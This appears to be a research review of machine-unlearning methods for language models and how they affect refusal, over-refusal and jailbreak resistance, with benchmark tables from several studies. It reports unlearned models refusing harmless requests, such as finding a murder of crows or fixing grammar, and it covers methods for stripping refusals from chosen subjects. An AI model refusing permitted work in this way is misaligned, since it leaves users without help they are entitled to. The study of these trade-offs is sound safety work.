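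RMU also hampers attacks that use the model's gradients to search for wording that draws out a harmful answer. Dang and colleagues point out that these gradients are close to zero when the representation hardly depends on the wording.

RMU might weaken a model's ability to recognise harm, because it acts on hazardous text even when a moderator only wants the text classified. O'Brien and colleagues' results with circuit breaking raise the same concern, so a developer whose model screens content should test whether it still recognises harm after RMU.

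The target can also be chosen deliberately. An early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) compared the model's activity when it was told it was a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism with its activity when it was told it was an expert. The method then pushed the model's activity on hazardous text in the novice direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a direction associated with truthful answers as the target. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained this way unlearned hazardous knowledge and also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The choice of target can therefore improve or damage behaviour outside the forget set, and a random target leaves that effect to chance.

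### Training the model to say "I don't know"

The remaining family uses ordinary training. The developer pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know", drawn from a list of templates, and makes that reply more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{IDK}}\mid x).$$

This loss reaches zero when the model is certain to give the reply, so training has a natural end. In the novelist's case, this is the only one of the five methods that produces an answer that looks honest, since the chatbot says it doesn't know where the novelist was born.

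A model trained to answer "I don't know" may still know the answer, because the loss changes how the model responds to a question without directly targeting the underlying fact. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way could still pick many of the right answers in a multiple-choice test. The training can also affect other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that such models answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions, as did models trained with DPO when "I don't know" was the preferred answer.

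The method also takes more preparation and training time than RMU. It needs questions, whereas RMU can use plain text, so Gu and colleagues had another language model turn biomedical papers into questions and answers. Training took about 211 minutes, compared with 4 for RMU on the same hardware. Replacing "I don't know" with plausible false details is another option, but that directly trains the model to make things up.

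Refusal training suits a developer who mainly wants to control what users see and who keeps the model on its own servers. It is a poor choice when the developer needs to remove the information itself from the model.

### What a retain set can protect

The retain loss usually takes one of two forms. The first is ordinary training on the answers in the retain set. The second is a KL penalty, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's:

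$$\mathcal{L}_r = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities for that prompt. RMU's second term does a similar job for representations.

Either form is an average over the prompts in the retain set, so it directly protects only the behaviour that those prompts sample. For example, if the retain set is 1,000 general knowledge questions, two unlearned models that answer all of them exactly as the original did have the same retain loss, even if one refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses 40%. A retain set without refusals may protect them indirectly, because different behaviours share weights, but the objective does not penalise the model for losing them. Over-refusal can likewise increase without penalty on harmless prompts that the retain set does not sample.

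Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that a retain set may do little to preserve behaviours unrelated to it. They ran gradient ascent and NPO with a KL penalty on TruthfulQA, and the models still became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. TruthfulQA contains little information about how a model treats harmless questions that sound dangerous. Five of the seven methods they tested also produced models that scored higher on TruthfulQA than the original model. They warn that this may reflect overfitting to that dataset. A developer should therefore check each behaviour on prompts that were not in the retain set.

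The retain set should therefore include harmful requests with refusals, harmless requests with alarming words, and questions that should get an "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues suggest, as future work, replaying examples of harmless requests during unlearning. A KL penalty on these examples preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. If the original complied with a fifth of harmful requests, the penalty would tend to preserve that rate. Ordinary training on well-written refusals could raise the refusal rate above the original's, but it might also increase over-refusal.

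Adding refusals about the forgotten subject to the retain set works better with gradient ascent or NPO than with RMU. With the first two, the forget loss makes a harmful answer less likely and the retain loss makes a refusal of the same request more likely, so the losses are compatible. With RMU they conflict, because the forget loss moves the representation of hazardous text towards $cu$ while the retain loss penalizes moving the representation of a very similar request.

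*The WMDP Benchmark* reports a related difficulty. The method worked better with a retain set of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, than with the harmless biology and computing texts collected for that purpose, because those closely related texts taught the model some of the removed knowledge again. The Wikitext retain set therefore left out the subjects nearest to the forget set, where damage is most likely.

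The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU with NPO, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both general ability and forgetting. They suspect that the retain loss preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. Raising the weight to 5 improved general ability further but weakened forgetting. The best weight also depends on how much data the model must forget. They used 5 for forgetting half of the data and 12 for forgetting 90%.

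### Changing fewer tokens or fewer layers

Since no retain set covers everything, some researchers try to make the change itself narrower. A passage about the novelist consists mostly of words such as "she" and "that", and gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting all of them. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, select the tokens that carry the unwanted information. In one version, they train two assistant models, one on all the data and one on the retain set only, and compare the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the two give each token. They select a token when

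$$|p_1 - p_2| > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold they tune. Both assistants will predict "that" about equally well, but only the first will expect "Lisbon". They then apply gradient ascent to each selected token and its two neighbours on either side, together with ordinary training on the retain set. The assistants can be simple statistical models that count short word sequences, which take up very little memory.

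The fair comparison is with the same procedure without token selection. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, both versions removed almost all of the targeted knowledge. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 in the original model to 0.17 without selection and 0.20 with it. On TOFU, selection with the simple assistants raised the truthfulness score on the retain set from 0.39 to 0.44 but lowered the score on real-world facts from 0.73 to 0.62. Selection therefore helped a little on the retained data but not consistently elsewhere. These scores measure factual knowledge, so they would not show a change in refusals.

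Other methods restrict which layers change. RMU usually updates three neighbouring layers, which saves enough memory to make it practical on models with 34 billion weights. Dang and colleagues tested steering at each layer of Zephyr-7B, from layer 3 to the last layer. With the usual setting of $c = 6.5$, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at later ones. Representations grow longer as text passes through the network, and once they are longer than $c$, training fails to move them to the target. Adaptive RMU, a variant from the same paper, makes the target five times as long as each text's original representation and works at most layers.

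With steering at layer 7, adaptive RMU made the model forget more of the targeted knowledge than ordinary RMU did, but it also lowered its general knowledge score slightly more. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8% with ordinary RMU and to 23.7% with the adaptive version, compared with about 25% for guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 58.1%, the ordinary RMU model 56.8% and the adaptive one 55.0%.

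Updating only three of a model's 32 layers can still change its behaviour broadly, because every later layer uses their output. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticises RMU for disturbing all the features in a representation alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap there. It proposes altering only the features tied to the forget set. If those include features that help the model recognise a dangerous request, even this more selective change could weaken its refusals.

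## Checking refusals after harmful content is unlearned

Checking only whether a model still produces harmful content after unlearning can give a perfect score to a broken model. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) ran some of the earliest unlearning experiments on language models and counted blank output as a success. They applied gradient ascent to harmful questions and answers, then used a moderation model to judge the resulting answers. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the share of answers judged harmful fell from 54% to 2% on questions from the forget set, and from 51.5% to 1% on similar questions outside it. Most of the unlearned models' answers were blank space or meaningless strings.

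They accepted this because they were writing for developers who can collect bad answers cheaply, for instance from user reports, but can't pay people to write good ones. Without good answers to learn from, training can only push the model away from the bad ones. They also argued that one harmful answer can destroy the trust that hundreds of good answers have built, so a developer with little money should stop the harm first.

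A polite refusal, a blank and a row of symbols all count as harmless when a model's harmful rate is calculated, so a model that prints blanks whatever anyone asks has a rate of 0%. Yao and colleagues found that after about 1,000 batches of plain gradient ascent, OPT-1.3B, a small model, answered both harmful and ordinary questions with nonsense. When they asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it printed the word "Answer" over and over. They then added a penalty for changing ordinary answers, which kept those answers at roughly their original quality. But they measured that quality on factual questions, so they couldn't have seen whether the model had begun to reject harmless questions that sound dangerous.

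### What MUBENCH measured

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called MUBENCH to detect this kind of damage. It combines 18 datasets. Four contain harmful requests, including AdvBench, which has 520 instructions on topics such as crime, threats and misinformation. Two contain harmless requests with alarming words. XSTest has 250 handwritten ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and OKTest has 300 that GPT-4 wrote. The other 12 test usefulness. Most of these have fixed answers, but in MT-Bench the model holds open-ended conversations and GPT-4o rates its replies from 1 to 10.

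They tested seven methods on three models: LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Four of the methods are gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and subtracting a task vector. The other three are variants of these. "Gradient ascent with mismatch" also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests. Ethos tries to subtract only the harmful part of a task vector, and SKU adds losses when training the copy of the model that supplies the vector. They used the same forget set of 1,400 harmful examples throughout, and stopped training before the models began to print blanks or random text.

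A classifier labeled the answers to harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues say they count only direct refusals, and they do exclude blank and irrelevant answers. But the classifier also counts answers that correct a false assumption, present two sides of a question, add a disclaimer or say "I don't know". For the harmless requests, three people read the answers and counted only full refusals, which state that the model won't answer.

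These are the results for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B:

| Method | AdvBench: harmful requests refused | XSTest: harmless requests refused | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.08% | 8.00% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 98.67% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 99.91% | 99.67% | 3.55 |
| NPO | 99.42% | 54.80% | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 99.97% | 46.00% | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 97.69% | 57.20% | 4.27 |
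| RMU | 79.04% | 8.00% | 5.06 |
| SKU | 73.46% | 8.88% | 5.25 |

The paper's caption for the AdvBench figures mistakenly describes lower values as better, when a higher refusal rate is the desired result.

Every method that substantially increased refusals of harmful requests also made the model refuse far more harmless ones. After gradient ascent, the model refused to say where to find a murder of crows, misinterpreting the question as one about hurting birds. It also refused to correct the grammar in a short paragraph about a lost purse, on the grounds that the paragraph contained harmful language. Refusals like these help explain why the MT-Bench score nearly halved. The average score on the other usefulness tests fell much less, from 51.25 to 47.92. Many of those tests are multiple choice, so the model has little opportunity to refuse.

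RMU hardly changed anything, which is surprising given how much hazardous biology knowledge it removed in other experiments. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the extra loss terms that RMU and SKU use to protect the model's general ability. The study's stopping rule may also be responsible, because RMU makes the model's processing of harmful text meaningless, and they had limited training to keep the models from giving meaningless answers.

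### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A refusal is only useful if the model can tell which requests deserve one. A simple measure of this is the gap between the two refusal rates. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $S$ the share of harmless ones, then

$$D = H - S.$$

A model that sorts every request correctly has a gap of 100 points. A model that refuses at random has a gap of about zero, however often it refuses. For LLaMA-2-Chat, the AdvBench and XSTest figures give:

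- original model: 78.08 − 8.00 = 70.1 points
- gradient ascent: 100 − 98.67 = 1.3 points
- NPO: 99.42 − 54.80 = 44.6 points
- task vector: 99.97 − 46.00 = 54.0 points

After gradient ascent, the model refused every harmful request in AdvBench but had almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Given 50 requests like those in AdvBench and 50 harmless ones like those in XSTest, the original model would respond appropriately to about 85. The model after gradient ascent would respond appropriately to about 51, little better than chance.

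These gaps are only illustrative because the two sets of requests differ in more than harmfulness. The counting rules also differ, so an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then helps can count as a refusal on AdvBench but not on XSTest. This makes every gap look larger than it should. The gaps also depend on which harmless requests are used. With OKTest in place of XSTest, the gap is 73.4 points for the original model and 43.7 after gradient ascent, so it still shrinks, but by much less than with XSTest.

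Ethos seems to lose almost nothing on that comparison, with a gap of 72.7 points. But when asked where to find a murder of crows, the Ethos version of LLaMA-2-Chat replied that there is no such thing. Under the rules for judging harmless requests, any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance even if it's wrong, so a model can avoid over-refusal and still be unhelpful.

The gap also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a developer may reasonably disagree. Suppose that answering a harmful request is $w$ times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and that the model receives $k$ alarming but harmless requests for every harmful one. Then the unlearning does more good than harm if

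$$w\,(H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}) > k\,(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}).$$

Gradient ascent raised $H$ by 21.92 points and $S$ by 90.67. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, gradient ascent is worth using only when a harmful answer is more than 4.1 times as bad as a needless refusal. The threshold is 2.2 for NPO and 1.7 for the task vector. With ten harmless requests for every harmful one, the thresholds rise to about 41, 22 and 17. Someone worried about instructions for a deadly weapon might accept any of these, but someone running a customer help desk probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the damage to ordinary conversation that MT-Bench measured.

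### Why forgetting makes a model refuse

Zhao and colleagues attribute the new refusals to a shift in the model's internal activity towards the region already associated with refusal. They recorded activity in the last layer just after the model had processed each prompt, then reduced it to two dimensions and plotted it. In the original LLaMA-2-Chat, the harmful prompts it refused were clearly separated from those it answered. Gradient ascent moved both harmful and harmless prompts towards the refused group, whereas RMU left them where they were.

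This fits the refusal rates, but it is limited evidence of why the models refuse. The plotted activity is what the model uses to choose the first word of its reply, so two models that are both about to write "I cannot" will probably look similar at that point, whatever made them refuse. The plots do suggest that gradient ascent sets off refusals the model had already learned. A stronger test would be to push the activity back out of the refusal region and check whether the harmful answers return.

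### Whether the harmful knowledge is gone

That test would also be relevant to a larger claim in the same paper, that unlearning deals with the root of the problem by erasing harmful knowledge. The paper's evidence is that some unlearned models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak against LLaMA-2-Chat fell from 53.28% to 1.25% after gradient ascent.

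But a model that refuses almost everything will resist most jailbreaks whether or not it still contains harmful knowledge. The NPO results make erasure seem even less likely. The NPO model refused 99.42% of the plain requests in AdvBench, yet jailbreaks against it succeeded 39.32% of the time on average. If unlearning had erased the harmful content, rewording a request shouldn't have brought so much of it back. MUBENCH doesn't test harmful knowledge directly, as WMDP does with multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether the content was erased.

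Another check is to train the unlearned model further. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Qwen2.5-3B, which raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 62.9% to 79.6%. When they then trained it on part of the forget set, the rate fell to 57.7%. The original model's rate fell to 54.8% after further training, so the unlearned model's advantage shrank from 16.7 points to 2.9.

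They take such reversals as a sign that the model was suppressing the harmful material but still contained it. Since the further training used some of the forgotten material, it may also have retaught the model some of it. Either way, a higher refusal rate isn't evidence of erasure, so a developer who wants to claim that harmful knowledge is gone has to test for the knowledge itself.

### Models that refuse little to begin with

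Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna, unlike LLaMA-2-Chat, have had no preference training, so they have fewer learned refusals for unlearning to trigger. In those two models, the harmful prompts they refused and those they answered lay close together, with no distinct region for refusals.

Vicuna is a good comparison for LLaMA-2-Chat because both were built from LLaMA-2 and Zhao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on both with the same settings. Vicuna's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 21.54% to 32.12%, about half the increase in LLaMA-2-Chat, even though Vicuna's had much more room to rise. Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral. Gradient ascent cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 74.15% to 60.61% in the version with preference training, but raised it from 76.99% to 84.86% in the version without it.

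But Zhao and colleagues' own NPO results contradict their claim that only LLaMA-2-Chat became significantly safer:

| Model | AdvBench refusals before and after NPO | XSTest refusals before and after | MT-Bench before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | 78.08% → 99.42% | 8.00% → 54.80% | 4.96 → 4.07 | 70.1 → 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.65% → 98.85% | 0% → 11.60% | 5.64 → 5.49 | 8.7 → 87.3 |
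| Vicuna-7B | 21.54% → 76.15% | 0% → 8.80% | 5.21 → 5.06 | 21.5 → 67.4 |

NPO made Mistral and Vicuna much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, though it slightly lowered their MT-Bench scores. All three models were trained with the same NPO settings, so a gentler procedure can't explain the difference from LLaMA-2-Chat. One likely reason is that LLaMA-2-Chat already refused most harmful requests, so further training mostly made it refuse more harmless ones, while Mistral and Vicuna still had many harmful requests to learn to refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that over-refusal increased most in the model that already over-refused the most.

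Despite Mistral's improvement, jailbreaks still succeeded against it 75.68% of the time, compared with 87.01% before unlearning, and its average score on the general usefulness tests fell from 55.56 to 50.65. The success rate of jailbreaks against Vicuna hardly changed. The broad definition of a refusal may also inflate the AdvBench figure. For example, when asked how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency, the NPO version of Mistral condemned the idea and then described the security of such agencies in general terms.

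The refusal-region explanation doesn't account for these results either. The plots for Mistral and Vicuna covered gradient ascent and RMU but not NPO, and nobody examined how NPO produced so many refusals in a model that apparently had no refusal region.

### Newer language models

All three models in MUBENCH date from 2023. Li and colleagues tested more recent ones and proposed a method, FDCU, that they say makes models safer with almost no loss of usefulness. It runs gradient ascent with two restrictions on weight updates. One shrinks updates to weights that matter for ordinary text. The other largely blocks updates to weights that didn't contribute to the harmful answers, because changing those weights could suppress the answers without removing what produces them.

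The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests, with jailbreaks included, and scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Refusals: original | Gradient ascent | FDCU | MMLU: original | Gradient ascent | FDCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 79.6% | 91.0% | 59.1% | 50.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6% | 86.9% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 76.9% | 72.3% | 76.3% |

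FDCU clearly beats gradient ascent on both measures. The answers also became less harmful when rated from 1 to 5 by a second model, so the gain isn't just from models inserting words of refusal.

But Li and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, and a steady MMLU score does little to rule it out. In MUBENCH, NPO lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's average on the general tests by only about one point, while refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 55%. FDCU could have caused an equally large rise despite the small change in MMLU. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the most worrying case because it already refused nearly 80% of the harmful requests, much as LLaMA-2-Chat did.

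Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in *DualOptim+*. Their method changes the optimiser, the part of training that turns gradients into updates. Optimisers usually smooth updates with running averages of past gradients. DualOptim+ keeps one average shared by the forget and retain losses, plus a separate correction for each, to reduce interference when the losses conflict.

The starting model, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, gave safe responses to only 46.44% of harmful requests. It was then trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 harmful ones with safe replies. The paper calls this "targeted unlearning", though it is the same procedure as standard safety training. The share of safe responses rose to 97.43%, and the average score on five usefulness tests rose from 30.61 to 32.81. Refusals on XSTest rose from 0.40% to 28.13%.

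Zhong and colleagues say that their method effectively mitigates exaggerated safety behaviour. Its over-refusal rate was 28.13%, slightly lower than the 29.20% and 30.27% of two other optimisers they tried, but ordinary joint training reached 28.00%. With 250 prompts and three runs, the difference from joint training is one answer out of 750. The new optimiser therefore did not change the trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

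Unlearning may still have been worthwhile for this model. Harmful answers fell by 51 points, while needless refusals rose by 28. If harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming are equally common, the change is an improvement as long as a harmful answer is more than about half as bad as a needless refusal. Like Mistral, the model had refused very little at the start.

### Models that read images

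Over-refusal is easier to study in multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, because whether a question is harmful can depend on the picture. For instance, asking how to make the object in a photograph is harmless if the photograph shows a cake. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) made the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 unlearn harmful questions and answers, then asked it the same questions about harmless pictures.

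After being trained to refuse the harmful questions, the 7-billion-weight model refused 100% of them, a perfect score on the usual measure. But it also refused 100% of the same questions about harmless pictures, while the original model had refused none of those. Apparently, it had learned to recognise the questions and ignore the pictures. Other measures did not reveal this problem. The average on general benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 63.7, and GPT-4o rated the model's answers to the retain set at 85.4 out of 100.

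They added the missing examples by also training the model, during unlearning, on questions from the forget set paired with harmless pictures and the original model's answers. Needless refusals fell, though only to 30.3%. The model still refused every harmful question in the forget set and 99.7% of those outside it. This is the clearest evidence so far that a retain set protects helpfulness best when it contains harmless requests similar to the forbidden ones. However, the test used the same kind of pairs as the training, so needless refusals may have fallen less for other harmless requests.

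After unlearning with gradient ascent, the same model gave no harmful answers and no explicit refusals. Its average on general benchmarks fell to 15.3, and its answers to the retain set scored zero. The unlearning would have looked completely successful if judged only by the rate of harmful answers.

Another study found that unlearning could cause little over-refusal. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning with supervised safety training, which teaches a model to refuse from examples, on the same family of models. They measured needless refusals on SPA-VL, a set of questions about images that none of the methods had trained on. The original model refused 14.7% of the harmless questions, compared with 16.6% after unlearning with NPO, 18.1% after unlearning with RMU, and 68.7% after safety training. *Safety Mirage* attributes the difference to certain words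 that happened to appear mostly in the harmful questions in the safety data, which led the model to refuse when it saw those words. Neither unlearning method trains on refusals, so neither can pick up that shortcut in the same way.

Both unlearning methods also made the model give far fewer harmful answers. On VLGuard, the dataset that supplied the training examples, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 64.25% to 2.49% with NPO and 1.29% with RMU. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell by only one or two points.

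What the models did in place of answering is less reassuring:

| Model | Harmful answer | Irrelevant answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| Supervised safety training | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

RMU achieved its low rate of harmful answers almost entirely by making the model give irrelevant ones. Under MUBENCH's rule, which doesn't count irrelevant answers as refusals, the model would have a refusal rate of under 5% and would look no safer than the original. Under the rule that *Safety Mirage* uses, it is about 99% safe. Its over-refusal rate is also low because it rarely refuses any request, including harmless ones.

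VLGuard has both harmful and harmless questions, so it gives a fairer comparison of refusal rates than AdvBench and XSTest do. The gap in explicit refusals between harmful and harmless questions is 5.3 points for the original model, 3.5 after RMU, 48.6 after NPO and 95.3 after safety training. The safety-trained model needlessly refused only 4.5% of harmless questions on VLGuard, the dataset it was trained on, but the rate was 15 times higher on SPA-VL. NPO did less well than safety training on VLGuard but far better on SPA-VL.

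Whether an irrelevant answer is acceptable depends on how the model is used. In an image-captioning tool, an off-topic reply to a request for bomb-making instructions does little damage. In a chatbot, it leaves the user unsure whether the model has misunderstood, and someone who asks about suicide isn't pointed towards help. It may also mislead a tester, who can't tell from it whether the model detected the danger.

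### Designing the check

A developer can avoid most of these problems by pairing each harmful test request with a harmless one that has similar wording, such as a request for help making a bomb with a request for help making a cake. Neither the requests nor close variants of them should appear in the forget set or the retain set. The same people or classifier should then sort all the answers into four categories: full refusal, partial refusal, blank or irrelevant answer, and genuine answer. Anyone who later disagrees about which categories count as safe can recalculate the rates without running the test again.

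Small test sets can't reliably show small differences in refusal rates. If a model refuses 28% of 250 harmless requests, the 95% margin of error is about 5.6 points in either direction. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,900 requests. Giving the original and unlearned models the same requests helps, because the developer can then look only at the requests they handle differently.

The check also needs open-ended tasks like those in MT-Bench, since multiple-choice scores barely changed in models that had become almost useless in conversation. It should start by measuring the original model's refusal rates. NPO helped Mistral, which had refused few harmful requests, far more than it helped LLaMA-2-Chat. A model that already refuses most harmful requests has less to gain from unlearning more harmful examples and, based on the evidence from LLaMA-2-Chat, more to lose.

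## Removing refusals on one subject without losing them on others

Some products need a model that refuses less. A hospital's chatbot must be able to tell a pharmacist what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and a security firm's assistant must be able to explain how a captured virus spreads. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical chatbots, which have to offer advice that a general chatbot might be right to withhold. Retraining a model for every such product is expensive, so they asked whether unlearning could remove refusals on one subject while keeping them on others.

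Here the behaviour to forget is refusal. Mushtaq and colleagues collected requests that a model refused and used its refusals as the forget set for NPO. This method makes those refusals less probable without requiring anyone to write the answers the model should give instead.

The researchers tested two open models with 7 billion weights each, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two target subjects: cybersecurity, represented by requests for help with attacks, and "safety", which here means physical safety. They then measured refusals on seven subjects, including both targets.

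### How far the losses spread

The first seven rows give refusal scores in per cent. The last two give needless refusals on XSTest and accuracy on MMLU.

| Subject | Mistral: original | Cybersecurity targeted | Safety targeted | Qwen: original | Cybersecurity targeted | Safety targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
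| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |
| Needless refusals | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Targeting safety lowered Mistral's scores on safety, cybersecurity and bias by about 57 points each, even though cybersecurity and bias were not targets. In both models, targeting safety reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting cybersecurity did.

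Removing refusals on cybersecurity had much less effect on other subjects. Mistral's safety score on cybersecurity dropped from 94% to 64%, but its scores on other subjects fell by six points at most. Qwen's scores on other subjects fell by at most about ten points.

A drop measured in points can understate the damage when a model rarely refused to begin with. When safety refusals were the target, Mistral's privacy score fell by only 18.5 points, but the model lost two-thirds of its privacy refusals.

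### What counted as a refusal

For five of the subjects, another language model classified each answer as a refusal or not, with instructions to count changes of subject and harmless answers to harmful requests as refusals. Under these rules, a refusal could include the original Qwen model's reply to a question about whether to put a fork in a wall socket, which was a warning never to do so. If the forget set contained many replies like that one, the unlearning also pushed the models away from sound advice that a hospital would want to keep.

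The broad rule may also explain why the original models seem to refuse so many harmless prompts, 42% in Mistral and 51.5% in Qwen.

For bias and toxicity, the score is the share of answers that the judge found neither biased nor toxic. A typical bias question describes two people of different religions running from the scene of a crime and asks which of them is guilty. The right answer is that nobody can tell. After the safety unlearning, the judge found about 60% of Mistral's answers to such questions biased.

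Lowering the probability of a refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. In one attempt to remove Qwen's safety refusals, the model began to refuse in code. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short Python function that returned "False". The Qwen safety results in the table come from a different run, in which refusals fell.

The experiment also differs from what the hospital or the security firm needs. Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals of safety-benchmark requests, many of them harmful, whereas these developers want answers to legitimate questions. After cybersecurity unlearning, Mistral refused only 6% of the attack requests but 44.5% of the harmless prompts, slightly more than before. A security firm would want roughly the opposite. A forget set of needless refusals of professional questions might weaken refusals on other subjects less,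 but nobody has reported testing this.

### Why MMLU missed the damage

In Qwen, refusals on safety, the target subject, fell from 98% to 18%, but refusals on cybersecurity also fell, from 93% to 13%. MMLU slipped only from 71.7% to 71.5%, so the change would look precise to a developer who checked only the target subject and general knowledge. In Mistral, the losses on cybersecurity and bias came with a fall of only 1.1 points on MMLU.

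Because MMLU is multiple choice, a model that had lost every refusal could still get the same score.

The way the models were selected also partly explains the small falls. Mushtaq and colleagues used MMLU to choose which version of each model to keep, and accepted only those that had lost less than 3% on five MMLU subjects. The MMLU scores are therefore not independent evidence that the models are undamaged.

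As training on safety continued, the probabilities for the first token of Qwen's answers moved further from the original model's, on the untargeted subjects too. Measuring this shift takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write full answers, so a developer could use it as an early warning and then check the refusals directly.

### Restoring the other refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding a retain set with equal numbers of refusals from each of the other subjects. The set also included ordinary instructions, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They repeated the safety unlearning with several proportions of forget and retain examples and reported the best result.

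The share of the damage that the repair undid is

$$R = \frac{\text{score with repair} - \text{score without repair}}{\text{original score} - \text{score without repair}}.$$

For cybersecurity in Mistral, this is (69.5 − 10) / (67 − 10), or 104%. The other results were more mixed:

| Subject | Mistral: score with repair | Share of loss undone | Qwen: score with repair | Share of loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
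| Cybersecurity | 69.5 | 104% | 55 | 53% |
| Bias | 56.5 | 30% | 70 | 21% |
| Medical and legal | 26.0 | 32% | 37.5 | 50% |
| Privacy | 18 | 46% | 25 | 0% |
| Sensitive content | 33.3 | over 100% | 12.3 | 19% |
| Toxicity | 94 | none | 83 | 41% |

The repair barely interfered with the unlearning. Safety refusal rates were 40.9% in Mistral and 16.1% in Qwen, close to the rates without the repair. But Mistral still gave biased answers to more than 40% of the bias questions, compared with 3.5% in the original model, so the repaired model would be a poor choice for a hospital.

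A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the retain set was not the main obstacle. Mushtaq and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on a compliant model's answers to the safety requests, adding retained refusals in the same way. Mistral then scored 96% on bias and 99% on cybersecurity, and Qwen scored 85% and 75%, all higher than with unlearning. But both models lost general knowledge, with MMLU falling to 56.1% for Mistral and 63% for Qwen.

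This may be because refusals on different subjects use many of the same words. NPO makes an opening such as "I can't" less probable on one subject while the retain loss makes it more probable on the others. Fine-tuning trains the model to write something else on the target subject, so the two aims may conflict less.

That matters for the hospital, which can ask its own pharmacists for good answers. Training the model on those answers, with refusals on other subjects in the retain set, may well work better than unlearning. The model would still need the same checks, because Zhang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless answers also weakened alignment somewhat.

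Mushtaq and colleagues took the refusals in their retain set from the same subjects they later tested, so they don't show whether the repair would protect refusals on a subject missing from that set, such as election fraud. A developer can find out by leaving a few subjects out of the retain set and testing refusals on them afterwards.

### Why subjects lose refusals together

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' internal activity. They recorded it at the end of each request, in an early layer where previous work suggested that a model starts to determine whether it will refuse. They used 200 requests per subject to compute a direction representing that subject, then measured how closely activity on other subjects aligned with it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activity on safety requests. The safety direction overlapped with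 every other subject. The subjects that overlapped were broadly the ones that lost refusals after each intervention.

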